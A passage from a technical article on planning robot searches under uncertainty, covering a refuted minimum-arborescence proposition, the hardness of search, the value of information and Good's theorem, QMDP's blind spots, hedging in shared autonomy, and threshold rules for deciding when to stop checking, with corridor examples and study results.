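The ratio rule can fail when rooms share a passage. Suppose A is two steps to the left of the start, with probability 0.3, while B and C are three and four steps to the right, each with probability 0.35. A has the highest individual ratio, 0.15 against about 0.12 for B and 0.09 for C. But a robot that walks to C passes through B, so it covers a probability of 0.7 in four steps, a ratio of 0.175. Searching B and C before A takes 5.45 steps on average, while starting with A takes 5.85. *Exact and approximation algorithms for the expanding search problem* (Hermans, Leus and Matuschke, 2019) uses this idea of a group's "search density" in a related problem, where returning to a place already visited adds nothing to the search time.

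To find the best order, a planner may thus have to compare very many groups of rooms. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose a way to avoid this if every movement is certain to succeed. They state in Proposition 5 that the optimal policy is then a minimum arborescence, the set of one-way links with the lowest total weight that connects the start to every potential goal by exactly one path. Standard algorithms compute one quickly. They give the link from x to y the weight d(x, y)(1 − b(y)), the travel cost multiplied by the probability that y is not a goal, and equate the total weight with the optimal expected cost.

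An example with two equally likely rooms, one step to either side of the start, refutes this. The robot takes one step to the first room and, half the time, two more to the second. Its expected number of steps is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, whichever room it visits first. The links from the start to the two rooms each have weight ½, and a link between the rooms has weight 2 × ½ = 1, so the minimum arborescence consists of the two links from the start and has a total weight of 1.

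One mistake is to use a branching tree to plan for a robot that must follow a single path. The tree continues from the start to the second room without including the robot's walk back from the first, and it gives no order in which to visit the rooms. The other mistake is in the weights. The robot travels a leg only if it has not yet found the victim, and the probability of that depends on which rooms it has already searched, not on what it will find at the end of the leg.

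In the original corridor, the minimum arborescence always links the start directly to both rooms and weighs 1 + p. At p = 0.5 it weighs 1.5, below the optimal expected cost of 2.5. At p = 0.9 it weighs 1.9, above the optimal expected cost of 1.3, so the weight is neither a lower nor an upper bound on that cost. The proposition would still fail if the plan had to be a single unbranched route. At p = 0.9, the proposed weights add up to 2.8 for going to A first and 2.1 for going to B first, so a planner using them would choose B first, at a true expected cost of 4.7.

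The spanning tree solves a different problem. In *Approximation Algorithms for Discounted Graph Search with Norm Objectives*, Griesbach, Hommelsheim and Klimm (2026) place four classic problems in one framework. The problems differ in whether crossing a passage again takes any time, and in whether the aim is to reach rooms early on average or to reach the last one early. The four optimal values for the two rooms beside the start are as follows.

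| | Average arrival time | Arrival at the last room |
|---|---|---|
| Every crossing has its full cost | Search by a walking robot: 2 | Travelling salesperson path: 3 |
| Only the first crossing has a cost | Expanding search: 1.5 | Minimum spanning tree: 2 |

Expanding search suits a rescue team that must clear rubble from each road once and can then drive along it in negligible time. A minimum spanning tree suits such a team if it cares only about when it reaches the last village. Neither fits a robot walking through open corridors to one victim.

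Complexity theory gives an independent reason to reject Proposition 5. Trummel and Weisinger (1986), in *The Complexity of the Optimal Searcher Path Problem*, proved that finding the path with the lowest mean time to detect a stationary target is NP-hard. Koutsoupias, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1996), in *Searching a fixed graph*, proved the same for finding an item at an unknown node of a known graph. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. A GUSSP with one goal, deterministic movement and no landmarks can represent any such search, so Proposition 5 would imply P = NP.

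*A Constant-Factor Approximation for Directed Latency* (Blauth and Mousavi, 2025) includes a short argument that shows why planning a search is hard. It starts with the travelling salesperson problem, the problem of finding the shortest route that visits every place and returns to the start. It then adds many rooms at one distant spot. Getting there from any place means returning to the start and then making the same long journey. If that journey is long enough, the best search leaves the distant rooms until last. If there are enough of them, the delay before reaching them outweighs everything else, so the best search must begin with the shortest tour of the original places. A fast method for finding the best search would therefore also solve the travelling salesperson problem.

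Compiling a GUSSP into an SSP does not remove this difficulty. Algorithms solve an SSP in time polynomial in its number of states, but the compiled SSP can have exponentially many states. The number of beliefs alone does not determine how hard a search is. When a searcher may have to open the same boxes repeatedly, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, but Blackwell's rule is still optimal because moving between boxes is free. A walking robot with perfect recognition has only finitely many beliefs, but its problem is NP-hard.

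The problem is easier when the rooms lie along a line. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for the Expanding Search Problem* (Griesbach, Hommelsheim and colleagues, 2023) cites an algorithm that finds the best search in linear time in this case, if every room is equally likely to hold the target. But the result depends on the searcher recognising the target on arrival. *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (2024) proves that a search problem with an unreliable sensor is NP-hard even on a line.

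Planners can still look for a search whose cost is provably within a fixed factor of the optimum. Griesbach and colleagues report that, for equally likely rooms on a general map, the best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a cost of at most 3.59 times the optimum. They also prove that polynomial-time algorithms cannot come arbitrarily close to the optimum on every map unless P = NP. If the searcher can travel in straight lines, as a drone can over open ground, *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for the weighted Euclidean Minimum Latency Problem* (Skachkov and Dorn, 2026) gives an algorithm that comes within any margin of the optimum fixed in advance. It runs in polynomial time and allows unequal probabilities. The problem is much harder when routes take longer in one direction than the other. Blauth and Mousavi give the first polynomial-time algorithm for this case whose cost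 stays within a constant factor of the optimum, but the constant is around 80 million.

### Planning quickly in practice

These guarantees concern certain movement, while a real robot's wheels slip. For the general GUSSP, Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the compiled SSP and try to examine as little of it as possible. Heuristic search does this by using a rough estimate of the remaining cost to pass over unpromising states. An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true optimal cost, which ensures that an optimal solver will not discard the best plan. Theirs is

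$$h_{pg}(x) = \min_{g} \Big[ (1-b(g)) \min_{i \in g} d(x,i) \Big]$$

where d(x, i) is the cost of the shortest route to potential goal i. At the start of the corridor it equals the smaller of 1 − p and 2p, or 0.5 when p = 0.5, against a true cost of 2.5. It is admissible, but it becomes least informative when the agent knows most. If the robot finds A empty, it is certain that the victim is in B, three steps away. The factor 1 − b(g) is then 0 for the true configuration, and so is the estimate. The average distance to the nearest goal, weighted by the belief, would give 3 here and 1.5 at the start. It too is admissible, since no policy can beat being told the answer in advance, and it is never lower than h_pg.

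Saisubramanian and colleagues tested five planning methods in simulation. LAO\* finds an optimal policy. FLARES is a faster, approximate SSP solver, which they ran once with h_pg and once with an existing heuristic, h_min. The other two methods were the most-likely-goal and closest-goal shortcuts. The tests covered three tasks:

- A planetary rover looks for a good mineral sample among several known locations. Each move costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Taking a good sample costs 2 and taking a bad one costs 10.
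- A rescue robot must save all the victims in a building, given a list of possible locations. Moves have the same cost and reliability, and a rescue costs 2.
- An electric car buys and sells power while parked, without knowing when its owner will leave. The potential goals are departure times half an hour apart, and the car incurs a penalty if it leaves with less charge than the owner wanted. The data came from four months of charging on a university campus.

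The model is flexible enough to include goals that aren't places. The car's goal is a time that will arrive whatever the car does, so the car has to prepare for it instead of searching for it. The rover's goal is to have taken a good sample, because the large penalty for a bad sample matters only if the rover has to take the sample to discover its quality.

The table gives the cost of carrying out the plan, followed by the planning time in seconds, for the smallest rover problem and the largest problem of each type. The results are averages over 100 trials, and for the car also over 25 representative cases.

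| Problem | LAO\* (optimal) | FLARES, h_min | FLARES, h_pg | Most likely goal | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, 6 potential goals | 28.25; 14.99 s | 35.35; 1.08 s | 30.34; 0.17 s | 36.71; 0.07 s | 45.51; 0.06 s |
| Rover, 9 potential goals | 34.72; 832.56 s | 38.21; 7.56 s | 43.32; 1.73 s | 50.27; 0.88 s | 49.49; 0.45 s |
| Rescue, 6 potential goals | 90.89; 267.35 s | 94.21; 117.63 s | 103.77; 21.07 s | 101.67; 12.68 s | 92.94; 19.50 s |
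| Car, 6 potential goals | 3.46; 10.79 s | 4.89; 2.25 s | 5.96; 1.14 s | 7.15; 0.88 s | 8.17; 0.79 s |

With nine potential goals, the optimal solver needed almost 14 minutes to plan for the rover. FLARES with the new heuristic was about 480 times faster, but its plan had a 25% higher cost. A rover that plans once for a long drive can easily wait 14 minutes, while a rescue robot may not be able to. FLARES with the older heuristic looks like a good compromise on this problem, since it took less than eight seconds and its plan's cost was 10% above the optimum. But its lower cost compared with the new heuristic could be due to chance, because the standard error of each average is about 2.5.

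FLARES planned faster with h_pg than with h_min in all ten settings, but the plans it made with h_pg were more costly in six. The two shortcuts were usually faster still, although choosing the most likely goal took slightly longer than FLARES with h_pg in two of the rescue problems.

Saisubramanian and colleagues call the costs of the approximate methods comparable, which is fair only for the rescue task. In that task, both methods stayed within 12% of the optimum, probably because a robot that has to save everybody must visit many of the locations whatever order it chooses. The other tasks end at the first true goal, so a poor first choice matters more. Choosing the closest goal cost 61% more than the optimum on the smallest rover problem and more than twice the optimum for the car, where the closest goal is the earliest possible departure.

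The simulations also gave every possibility the same initial probability, so the method that chooses the most likely goal began with a tie and broke it at random. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how it performs when one possibility starts out more likely than the others.

A small demonstration on a mobile robot varied the initial belief about which of four locations held the victim, giving the true one a probability of 0.9, 0.25 or 0.1. In the workshop version of their paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues report the maximum number of informative places the optimal policy might visit before finding the victim. With perfectly reliable movement, the maximum is 1, 3 and 4 respectively. With slipping wheels, it is 4 in all three cases.

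None of the simulated problems contained a landmark. The agents could learn about a potential goal only by going there, so they never had to decide whether a detour to a better vantage point was worth taking.

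## When gathering information is worth its cost

Suppose a monitor at the start of the corridor shows room B. The robot can find out which room the victim is in by looking at the monitor once, because if B is empty the victim must be in A. The robot has to decide how much time or battery to spend on that look.

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before deciding. Let Q(b, a) be the expected total cost of plan a under belief b, and let b_o be the belief after observation o. Then

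$$\text{VOI}(b) = \min_a Q(b,a) \;-\; \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\, \min_a Q(b_o,a)$$

The first term is the expected cost of the plan the agent would choose now, and the second is the expected cost of the plan it would choose after the observation. The agent should make the observation if this difference exceeds the observation's cost.

### Why free information cannot hurt

The difference is never negative. Let a\* be the best plan without the observation. Then

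$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\, \min_a Q(b_o,a) \;\le\; \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\, Q(b_o,a^*) \;=\; Q(b,a^*) \;=\; \min_a Q(b,a)$$

The inequality holds because the agent can ignore the observation and follow a\*, so choosing a plan after the observation cannot raise the expected cost. The first equality holds because the agent's expected belief after the observation equals its current belief. The value is zero exactly when a single plan is optimal after every possible observation.

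This result is known as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On one view of probability, a horse's chance of winning given a little evidence is just as correct as its chance given a lot, and Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer to bet using the chance based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage included a proof in a 1954 book. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) gives the proof for POMDPs.

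Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free and that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, then chooses the plan with the highest expected value. It also assumes that observing changes neither the state of the world nor what any plan is worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows how the last assumption can fail. Learning the villain's name would spoil a crime novel, so a reader may rationally refuse a free plot summary.

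Another of Schwarz's examples involves a reliable predictor and two boxes. If she predicted that you would look out of the window, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box. You think the two predictions are equally likely. Without looking, you would take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which from your present point of view is worth only 50 cents on average. According to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, you should therefore not look.

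The theorem applies to looking at the monitor because looking doesn't move the victim or lengthen the corridor. It applies less directly when the robot must touch objects to learn about them. The robot in Yuan and Holladay's *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) pushes a mug to find out whether it can be moved, and if it can, the mug is no longer in the position the plan was based on. Such side effects should be counted against the value of the observation.

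The theorem also measures value by the agent's own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee better results for an agent with a mistaken model of its sensor.

### Uncertainty and usefulness

With a free look, the robot goes straight to the right room, at an expected cost of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p. Without one, the best it can do is 2 + 3p if p is below 1/3 and 4 − 3p if p is above. The value of the look is therefore

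$$\text{VOI}(p) = \begin{cases} 4p & \text{if } p \le 1/3 \\ 2 - 2p & \text{if } p \ge 1/3 \end{cases}$$

Without looking, the robot would start with B if the probability that the victim is in A is below 1/3. Looking then helps only if the victim is in A, in which case it saves four steps. Above 1/3, the robot would start with A, and looking saves two steps if the victim is in B.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two rooms is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the robot is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the rooms are equally likely.

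| Belief in A | Entropy (bits) | Value of the look | Worth one unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 0.92 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Breaks even |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.80 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.20 | No |

The value of looking peaks at p = 1/3, where the robot is indifferent between the two rooms, while entropy peaks at p = 1/2. If looking costs one unit, the robot should look only when p is between 1/4 and 1/2. A rule to look whenever entropy is above some threshold cannot reproduce this, because any threshold that makes the robot look at p = 0.3 also makes it look at p = 0.6. If the monitor were one step up a side passage, the round trip would cost two units, and the robot should never make it.

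An observation can reduce uncertainty and still be worth nothing. If p is 0.8 and the robot uses the sensor that is right 80% of the time instead of the monitor, a reading in favour of A raises p to 0.94 and a reading in favour of B lowers it to 0.5. On average, the entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.54 bits. But the robot should start with A after either reading, so a single reading has no value.

Two readings together, however, are worth about 0.13 steps. Both favour B 16% of the time, in which case p falls to 0.2 and the robot should switch to B, saving 0.8 steps. A planner that evaluates one reading at a time would never take the first, but one that rewards falling entropy would. With entropy, the planner also doesn't need to work out what it will do afterwards, but looking further ahead is the better remedy. The retrieval robot in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval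 under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, plans up to three information-gathering actions before deciding whether to grasp.

Reducing entropy works well when all the uncertainty matters to the task. *BayesContact* (2026) describes a robot that probes for a hole before inserting a peg. It chooses each probe by the expected reduction in the entropy of its belief about the hole's position and angle, both of which it needs to insert the peg. The method is less suitable when some of the uncertainty is irrelevant or hard to remove. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) warns that a robot rewarded for information gain may keep exploring states it is unsure about, even if they are unlikely to reveal a person's goal.

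### A planner that expects to know everything soon

Calculating the value of information exactly means planning over beliefs, which is expensive. A popular shortcut is QMDP, from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The planner first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives the cost Q\*(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then averages over its belief and picks the action with the lowest result:

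$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

QMDP averages action values over the states the agent might be in, as if the agent were uncertain of the state now but would know it from the next step on. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) notes that any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP is therefore incidental.

In the corridor without a monitor, QMDP estimates a cost of 4 − 3p for a step to the left, which is the true cost of trying A first. It estimates 2 + p for a step to the right, but the true cost of trying B first is 2 + 3p. The second estimate is too low because QMDP assumes that the robot will learn the victim's location in the middle cell and can turn back from there. QMDP therefore chooses B whenever p is below 1/2. The shortcut of going to the most likely room makes the same choices in this corridor, and both methods are wrong when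 p is between 1/3 and 1/2.

If the monitor is added back, with a look costing 0.5 units, and the robot can also stand still at a cost of 0.4, the QMDP scores at p = 1/3 are 2.07 for standing still, 2.17 for looking, 2.33 for stepping right and 3 for stepping left. The robot stands still because that has the lowest score. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it stands still forever, even though one look would have given it the information it needs. QMDP never chooses a more costly action to gain information, because its scores assume the robot will receive that information anyway.

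This is slightly different from never choosing an informative action, and the difference matters in the tiger problem, the best-known example in the field. An agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. In Arora and colleagues' version, opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the other gives nothing, and listening always locates the tiger but reduces the reward by 1. Listening first gives an expected reward of 99, compared with 50 for guessing.

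Arora and colleagues conclude that QMDP never listens. This is correct for a variant that samples a state from the belief and takes the best action for it, like the one in *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026), because listening is never the best action once the agent knows where the tiger is. But the averaging formula, which Arora and colleagues also print, assigns a value of 50 to opening each door and 99 to listening, so a planner using it does listen. The formula would also assign 99 to sitting in silence if that carried the same penalty as listening.

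Planners that simulate future observations can also undervalue information, though less severely than those that don't. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, which estimates the value of each action from random simulations. Gathering information helps only later, and only if the right actions follow, so POMCP tends to run few simulations of information-gathering actions. It would value these actions correctly if it had unlimited planning time.

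### Hedging

QMDP works much better when information arrives regardless of what the agent does, because no action is then more valuable for the information it brings. Javdani and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, argue that this is true of a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The person wants one of several objects, and the robot doesn't know which. Every joystick movement is evidence, because people tend to move efficiently towards what they want.

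The robot averages the cost of each possible movement over the goals, as QMDP does. Javdani and colleagues also call this hindsight optimization. It averages the minimum cost for each goal instead of minimising the average cost, so it estimates the cost the agent would face if it learned the goal at no cost before acting. In the corridor, this estimate is 2 − p, and the value of the monitor is the gap between the estimate and the true cost.

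Averaging makes the robot hedge by taking actions that help under several goals at once. If all the objects are on the far side of the table, the arm can start moving forward before the person's choice is clear. The usual alternative is to predict the goal and help only once confidence in the prediction is high enough. The robot can't hedge in the original corridor, because every step towards one room is a step away from the other. If both rooms opened off the same long passage, it could walk down the passage before choosing.

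In Javdani and colleagues' system, the robot updates its belief about the person's goal using only the person's joystick inputs. If it treated the arm's whole movement as evidence, its own help in moving the arm towards a likely object would make that object seem even more likely.

They tested the method in three studies, in which every participant tried every form of assistance.

In the first study, 10 people with experience in robotics used a joystick to make a robot pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Hedging was faster than predicting first and needed less joystick movement. But people felt more in control with the method that predicted first and tended to prefer it, although the preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked feeling that the hedging robot had "a mind of its own".

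In the second study, 23 people used a commercial assistive arm to spear one of three bites of food. They made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, predicting first, hedging, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself. Hedging was faster and succeeded more often than unassisted steering or predicting first, and people ranked it above predicting first. Full autonomy was faster still, but some people complained that it ignored the bite they wanted.

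The hard part of this task was turning the fork to point downwards at the beginning. That movement was the same for every bite, so the hedging robot could help with it immediately. The robot that predicted first gave no help for an average of 29.4 seconds, or 69% of the time, because its prediction of the goal was too uncertain. With hedging, the whole task took 18.5 seconds.

In the third study, 28 people tied ribbons around gift boxes while a robot beside them stamped the boxes. The robot had to avoid the box the person wanted. When hedging, it never came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand. When it predicted first and then committed, it came that close 0.44% of the time. Hedging took longer overall, 65.9 seconds compared with 60.6, because the robot kept replanning.

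The feeding study is good evidence for hedging when the goals share a difficult first step. It is weaker evidence for QMDP in general, since the robot never had to act to get its information. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) covers the opposite case, where an assistant learns what a person prefers only from their reactions to its proposals. In a simulated episode, a planner that looked ahead made a proposal that the person rejected, inferred the preferred goal from the rejection, and reached it. Planners that ignored what they could learn committed to the wrong goal and could not recover.

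### How many probes a robot should make

Some robots have to gather their own evidence before taking an action they cannot undo. In *Audit Before You Commit*, Abouagour and Min (2026) let a robot make zero, two or five exploratory probes before one final throw, push or turn. They then calculated how the best number of probes depends on how much larger a final error the designer would accept to save one probe (1 cm, for example).

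| Task | Five probes are best below | No probes are best above |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing darts | 0.06 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Turning a hinge | 0.012 rad | 0.17 rad |
| Pushing along a line | 1.9 cm | 35 cm |
| Pushing on a surface | 1.7 cm | 1.7 cm |

Two probes are best when the penalty per probe is between the two values. For darts, these values imply that the first two probes together reduced the average miss by about 2.4 cm and the next three by less than 0.2 cm. Returns do not always diminish like this. When the robot pushed an object across a surface, two probes helped less per probe than five did, so the robot should have made five or none. The same was true of the pair of sensor readings in the corridor.

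Abouagour and Min also study a robot whose sensor model is wrong. In their main simulated task, the robot taps a surface to locate a hole and then tries once to insert a peg. It failed 82% of the time without tapping and 23% of the time after five taps at well-chosen positions. But its model misplaced the edge of the hole by 2.1 mm. As the robot tapped more, its belief about the hole's position narrowed and more often excluded the true position, which happened in 16.9% of trials after eight taps at random positions. Correcting the 2.1 mm error reduced failures from 35.4% to 11.2% on new test cases. Tapping was worthwhile even with the faulty model, but a robot that used its own belief to decide when to stop would have been overconfident.

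The value of gathering information depends on the kind of probe as well as the number of probes. Mabrok (2026), in *Open-World Law-to-Action*, simulates a household robot that opens doors and drawers, using a vision-language model to guess what may be holding them shut. A drawer that won't move may be jammed, or it may be locked by something the robot hasn't noticed. Mabrok proves that touch alone cannot distinguish these cases, so pulling again doesn't help the robot decide whether to give up. The robot takes another look only if the expected increase in its chance of success outweighs the time spent looking. In one set of scenes, allowing a second look raised the number of completed tasks from 284 to 329 out of 366.

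Yuan and Holladay's robot uses a simpler rule. It plans as though every unknown will turn out well, and it tests a property only if a later step depends on it. For example, it strokes a pen on paper before storing it with the working pens. This rule avoids irrelevant tests without using probabilities, but it doesn't account for whether a relevant test takes too much effort. The robot completed 152 of 160 simulated trials, against 145 for a version that made a new plan from scratch after every surprise. Both versions ran the same tests, so the difference reflects how they replanned, not the value of testing.

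### Language models that look too little or too much

Language models that act as agents sometimes gather too much information and sometimes too little. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained on planning problems that have hidden rules. In one problem, the agent could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. Both versions found the same leading option, worth 93.29, within a few inspections. The base model inspected all 14 at a cost of 134 and ended with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, at a cost of 27, and ended with 66.29. In another problem, the base model began buying stock before it had learned the profits of all eight items, and could no longer afford the one it wanted. The trained model examined all eight before buying. These are only two examples, but they suggest that training can improve both an agent's willingness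 to gather information and its judgement about when to stop.

In one trial, a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2026, also probed for too long. It had to pick out an empty can by touch and did not settle on an answer in time (*GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, 2026). The information was useful only while the robot still had enough actions left to grasp and move the can.

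*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the opposite error, exploring too little, in agents that had to delegate work to one of two partners. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, the agents usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when the other was better. A standard algorithm that keeps sampling the less familiar option settled on the better partner.

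*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) compares agents that differ in how far they commit to a plan. The agents had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as they had seen. Bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed. The two approaches solved similar numbers of problems, but the bold agents made many more failed moves.

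Guessing saved few calls to the model unless the agents also received statistics such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8". With these statistics, the bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious ones. Some of the bold agents wrote a formal description of the building for a separate planning program and treated the more likely statements almost as facts. This did little harm because the statistics were accurate by construction. Huang and colleagues did not test misleading statistics, and none of their three models was among the strongest available. They recommend guessing when the background knowledge is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, and being cautious otherwise.

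Better information will not correct every such error. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured what agents in simple grid worlds represented internally about their surroundings and compared it with their moves. The agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Good's theorem assumes that an agent acts on what it learns, so even a free observation may be worth nothing to an agent that doesn't.

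## When to stop without being certain

Suppose the corridor robot has left a medical kit in thick smoke and estimates about a 50% chance that the victim can reach it. The robot can look again, deliver a second kit by a slower but more reliable method, or report success and leave. Nothing in the corridor ends the task automatically, so the robot has to weigh the consequences of stopping too soon against those of carrying on.

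### Ending the task as an action

Patek (2001), in *On partially observed stochastic shortest path problems*, analysed agents that cannot see their state but always recognise the end of the task. Under this assumption and the two usual ones about proper and improper policies, there is an optimal policy that does not change over time, and the Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution. Patek (2007), in *Partially Observed Stochastic Shortest Path Problems With Approximate Solution by Neurodynamic Programming*, applied the theory to the search for a target that moves at random on a grid. Perfect recognition is a natural assumption there if the searcher can tell when it has found the target.

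Hansen's 2007 model gives the agent a termination action instead. The agent always knows when it has stopped, so Patek's assumption about recognition still holds. A proper policy is also easy to find, because the agent can stop at once. In the later paper on suboptimality bounds, Hansen proves that choosing actions uniformly at random is a proper policy whenever one exists.

If the agent can stop without being certain it has reached the goal, a proper policy guarantees only that the task will end. Success affects the agent's choices only through the penalty for stopping in the wrong state, which the designer has to set.

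### One check or two

Let q be the robot's belief that the victim can reach the kit. If the robot declares success and is wrong, it loses 20 units. Delivering a second kit the slow way costs 6, guarantees success and ends the task. The robot can also pay c for a check that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent from one check to the next. The lowest expected cost satisfies

$$V(q) = \min\Big\{\, 20(1-q),\;\; 6,\;\; c + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid q)\, V(q_o) \Big\}$$

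where the three terms stand for declaring success, redoing the job and checking, and q_o is the belief after result o.

Without any checks, the robot should declare success if q is above 0.7 and redo the job if it is below. At q = 0.5 it should redo the job, at a cost of 6.

Now suppose a check adds a loss of 1. Half the time the result is positive and q rises to 0.9, where declaring success has an expected loss of 2. Otherwise q falls to 0.1 and the robot redoes the job, at a loss of 6. The total expected loss is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 5, so the check is worthwhile.

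After a positive result, the robot should stop checking and declare, which has an expected cost of 2. If it checked again, the second result would be positive with probability 0.82, raising q to 81/82, or 98.8%, and cutting the expected loss from declaring to 0.24. With probability 0.18 the result would be negative and the robot would be back at 50%, where its expected cost is 5. The expected cost of checking again is therefore 1 + 0.82 × 0.24 + 0.18 × 5 = 2.1. A second check after a negative result would be even less worthwhile, with an expected cost of 6.82 against 6 for redoing the job.

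If a check costs only 0.5, one positive result is no longer enough. The costs at 50% and 90% now depend on each other:

$$V(0.5) = 0.5 + \tfrac12 V(0.9) + \tfrac12 \times 6 \qquad\qquad V(0.9) = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.18\, V(0.5)$$

The solution is V(0.5) ≈ 4.23 and V(0.9) ≈ 1.46. Since 1.46 is less than the expected loss of 2 from declaring success at 90%, the robot should check a second time. If that check is also positive, the robot should declare success at 98.8%, because the expected loss of 0.24 is smaller than the loss a third check would add. If it is negative, the robot's confidence returns to 50% and it checks again.

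Starting from 50%, the robot still redoes the job after a single negative result. The difference arises because a needless second delivery wastes 6 units, while a false declaration costs 14 more than a second delivery would have.

### Why two thresholds are enough

Statisticians call this problem sequential testing. In the basic version, a decision maker takes one observation at a time until it chooses between two hypotheses, with a penalty for each observation and for a wrong choice. The lecture notes *Sequential hypothesis testing* (2023) credit the method to Wald in 1945 and the proof that it is optimal to Wald and Wolfowitz in 1948. Arrow and colleagues first studied the version with explicit penalties in 1949.

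The best rule uses two thresholds for q. The robot should redo the job if q is below the lower threshold, declare success if q is above the upper one, and check in between. The thresholds are about 0.295 and 0.891 when the penalty for a check is 1, and about 0.146 and 0.945 when it is 0.5.

If declaring success is best at 92% and at 98%, checking cannot be better at 95%. Suppose a robot at 95% could learn the result of a fair coin toss for free, and that heads would change its belief to 92% and tails to 98%. By Good's theorem, this information cannot raise the robot's expected loss. Since the robot would declare success after either result, its expected loss is the same as if it declared without seeing the toss. Declaring must therefore already be the best choice at 95%.

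The same argument works for any two beliefs b₁ and b₂ at which declaring is best, and any weight λ between 0 and 1. If L(b) is the expected cost of declaring at belief b, then

$$V(\lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda) b_2) \;\ge\; \lambda V(b_1) + (1-\lambda) V(b_2) \;=\; \lambda L(b_1) + (1-\lambda) L(b_2) \;=\; L(\lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda) b_2)$$

The inequality expresses the value of free information, and the last step holds because L is linear in the belief. V never exceeds L, so the two are equal at the belief in between.

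A set is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The beliefs at which declaring is best form a convex set, and so do those at which redoing the job is best. The two sets combined are not convex, because the beliefs at which the robot should check lie between them. In *Structural results for stopping time POMDPs* (Krishnamurthy, 2016), the agent has only one way to stop, so the whole stopping region is convex. If there are only two hidden states, finding the optimal policy then requires finding only one threshold. With three or more, the boundary is a curve or surface and is harder to compute.

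A limit on the number of checks moves the thresholds closer together. With a penalty of 1 per check, a robot with no checks left should declare success at any belief above 0.7. With one check left, it should check if its belief is between about 0.353 and 0.879. With no limit, as above, it should check between 0.295 and 0.891. So the robot should accept weaker evidence as its checks run out, because it has fewer chances left to correct a misleading result.

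### What happens as checks become cheaper

The next table shows the best policy for a robot that starts at 50%. In a false declaration, the robot reports success while the kit is out of reach.

| Cost of a check | Declares at | Redoes the job at | Average number of checks | Probability of a false declaration | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 5% | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 10% | 1.65 | 0.55% | 4.23 |
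| 0.1 | 99.86% | 1.2% | 3.08 | 0.068% | 3.35 |
| 0.01 | 99.985% | 0.14% | 4.37 | 0.0076% | 3.05 |
| 0.001 | 99.998% | 0.015% | 5.62 | 0.00085% | 3.01 |

As the cost of a check falls toward zero, the total cost approaches 3, because even a robot that always knew whether the job had succeeded would have to redo it half the time. Each positive result multiplies the odds of success by nine, so a tenfold fall in the cost of a check justifies only about one more check.

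With a poor sensor, the robot might need many more checks, but the average number is still limited. Stopping at once gives a loss of 6, and even perfect information could not reduce the loss below 3, so checking can save at most 3 units. If each check adds c to the loss, the best policy therefore cannot average more than 3/c checks. *Sequential hypothesis testing* proves a general version of this bound. The bound is far from tight in this example, since at c = 0.01 it allows 300 checks, while the best policy averages between four and five.

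If each check adds no loss, the bound disappears and no policy that eventually stops is best. The robot incurs a loss only when it stops, so checking forever has a total loss of 0, which is lower than 3. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis excluded this kind of zero-loss loop from their theorem. A designer could require the robot to stop eventually, but there would still be no best policy, because the robot could always reduce its expected loss a little by checking more before it stopped.

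### Agents that never finish

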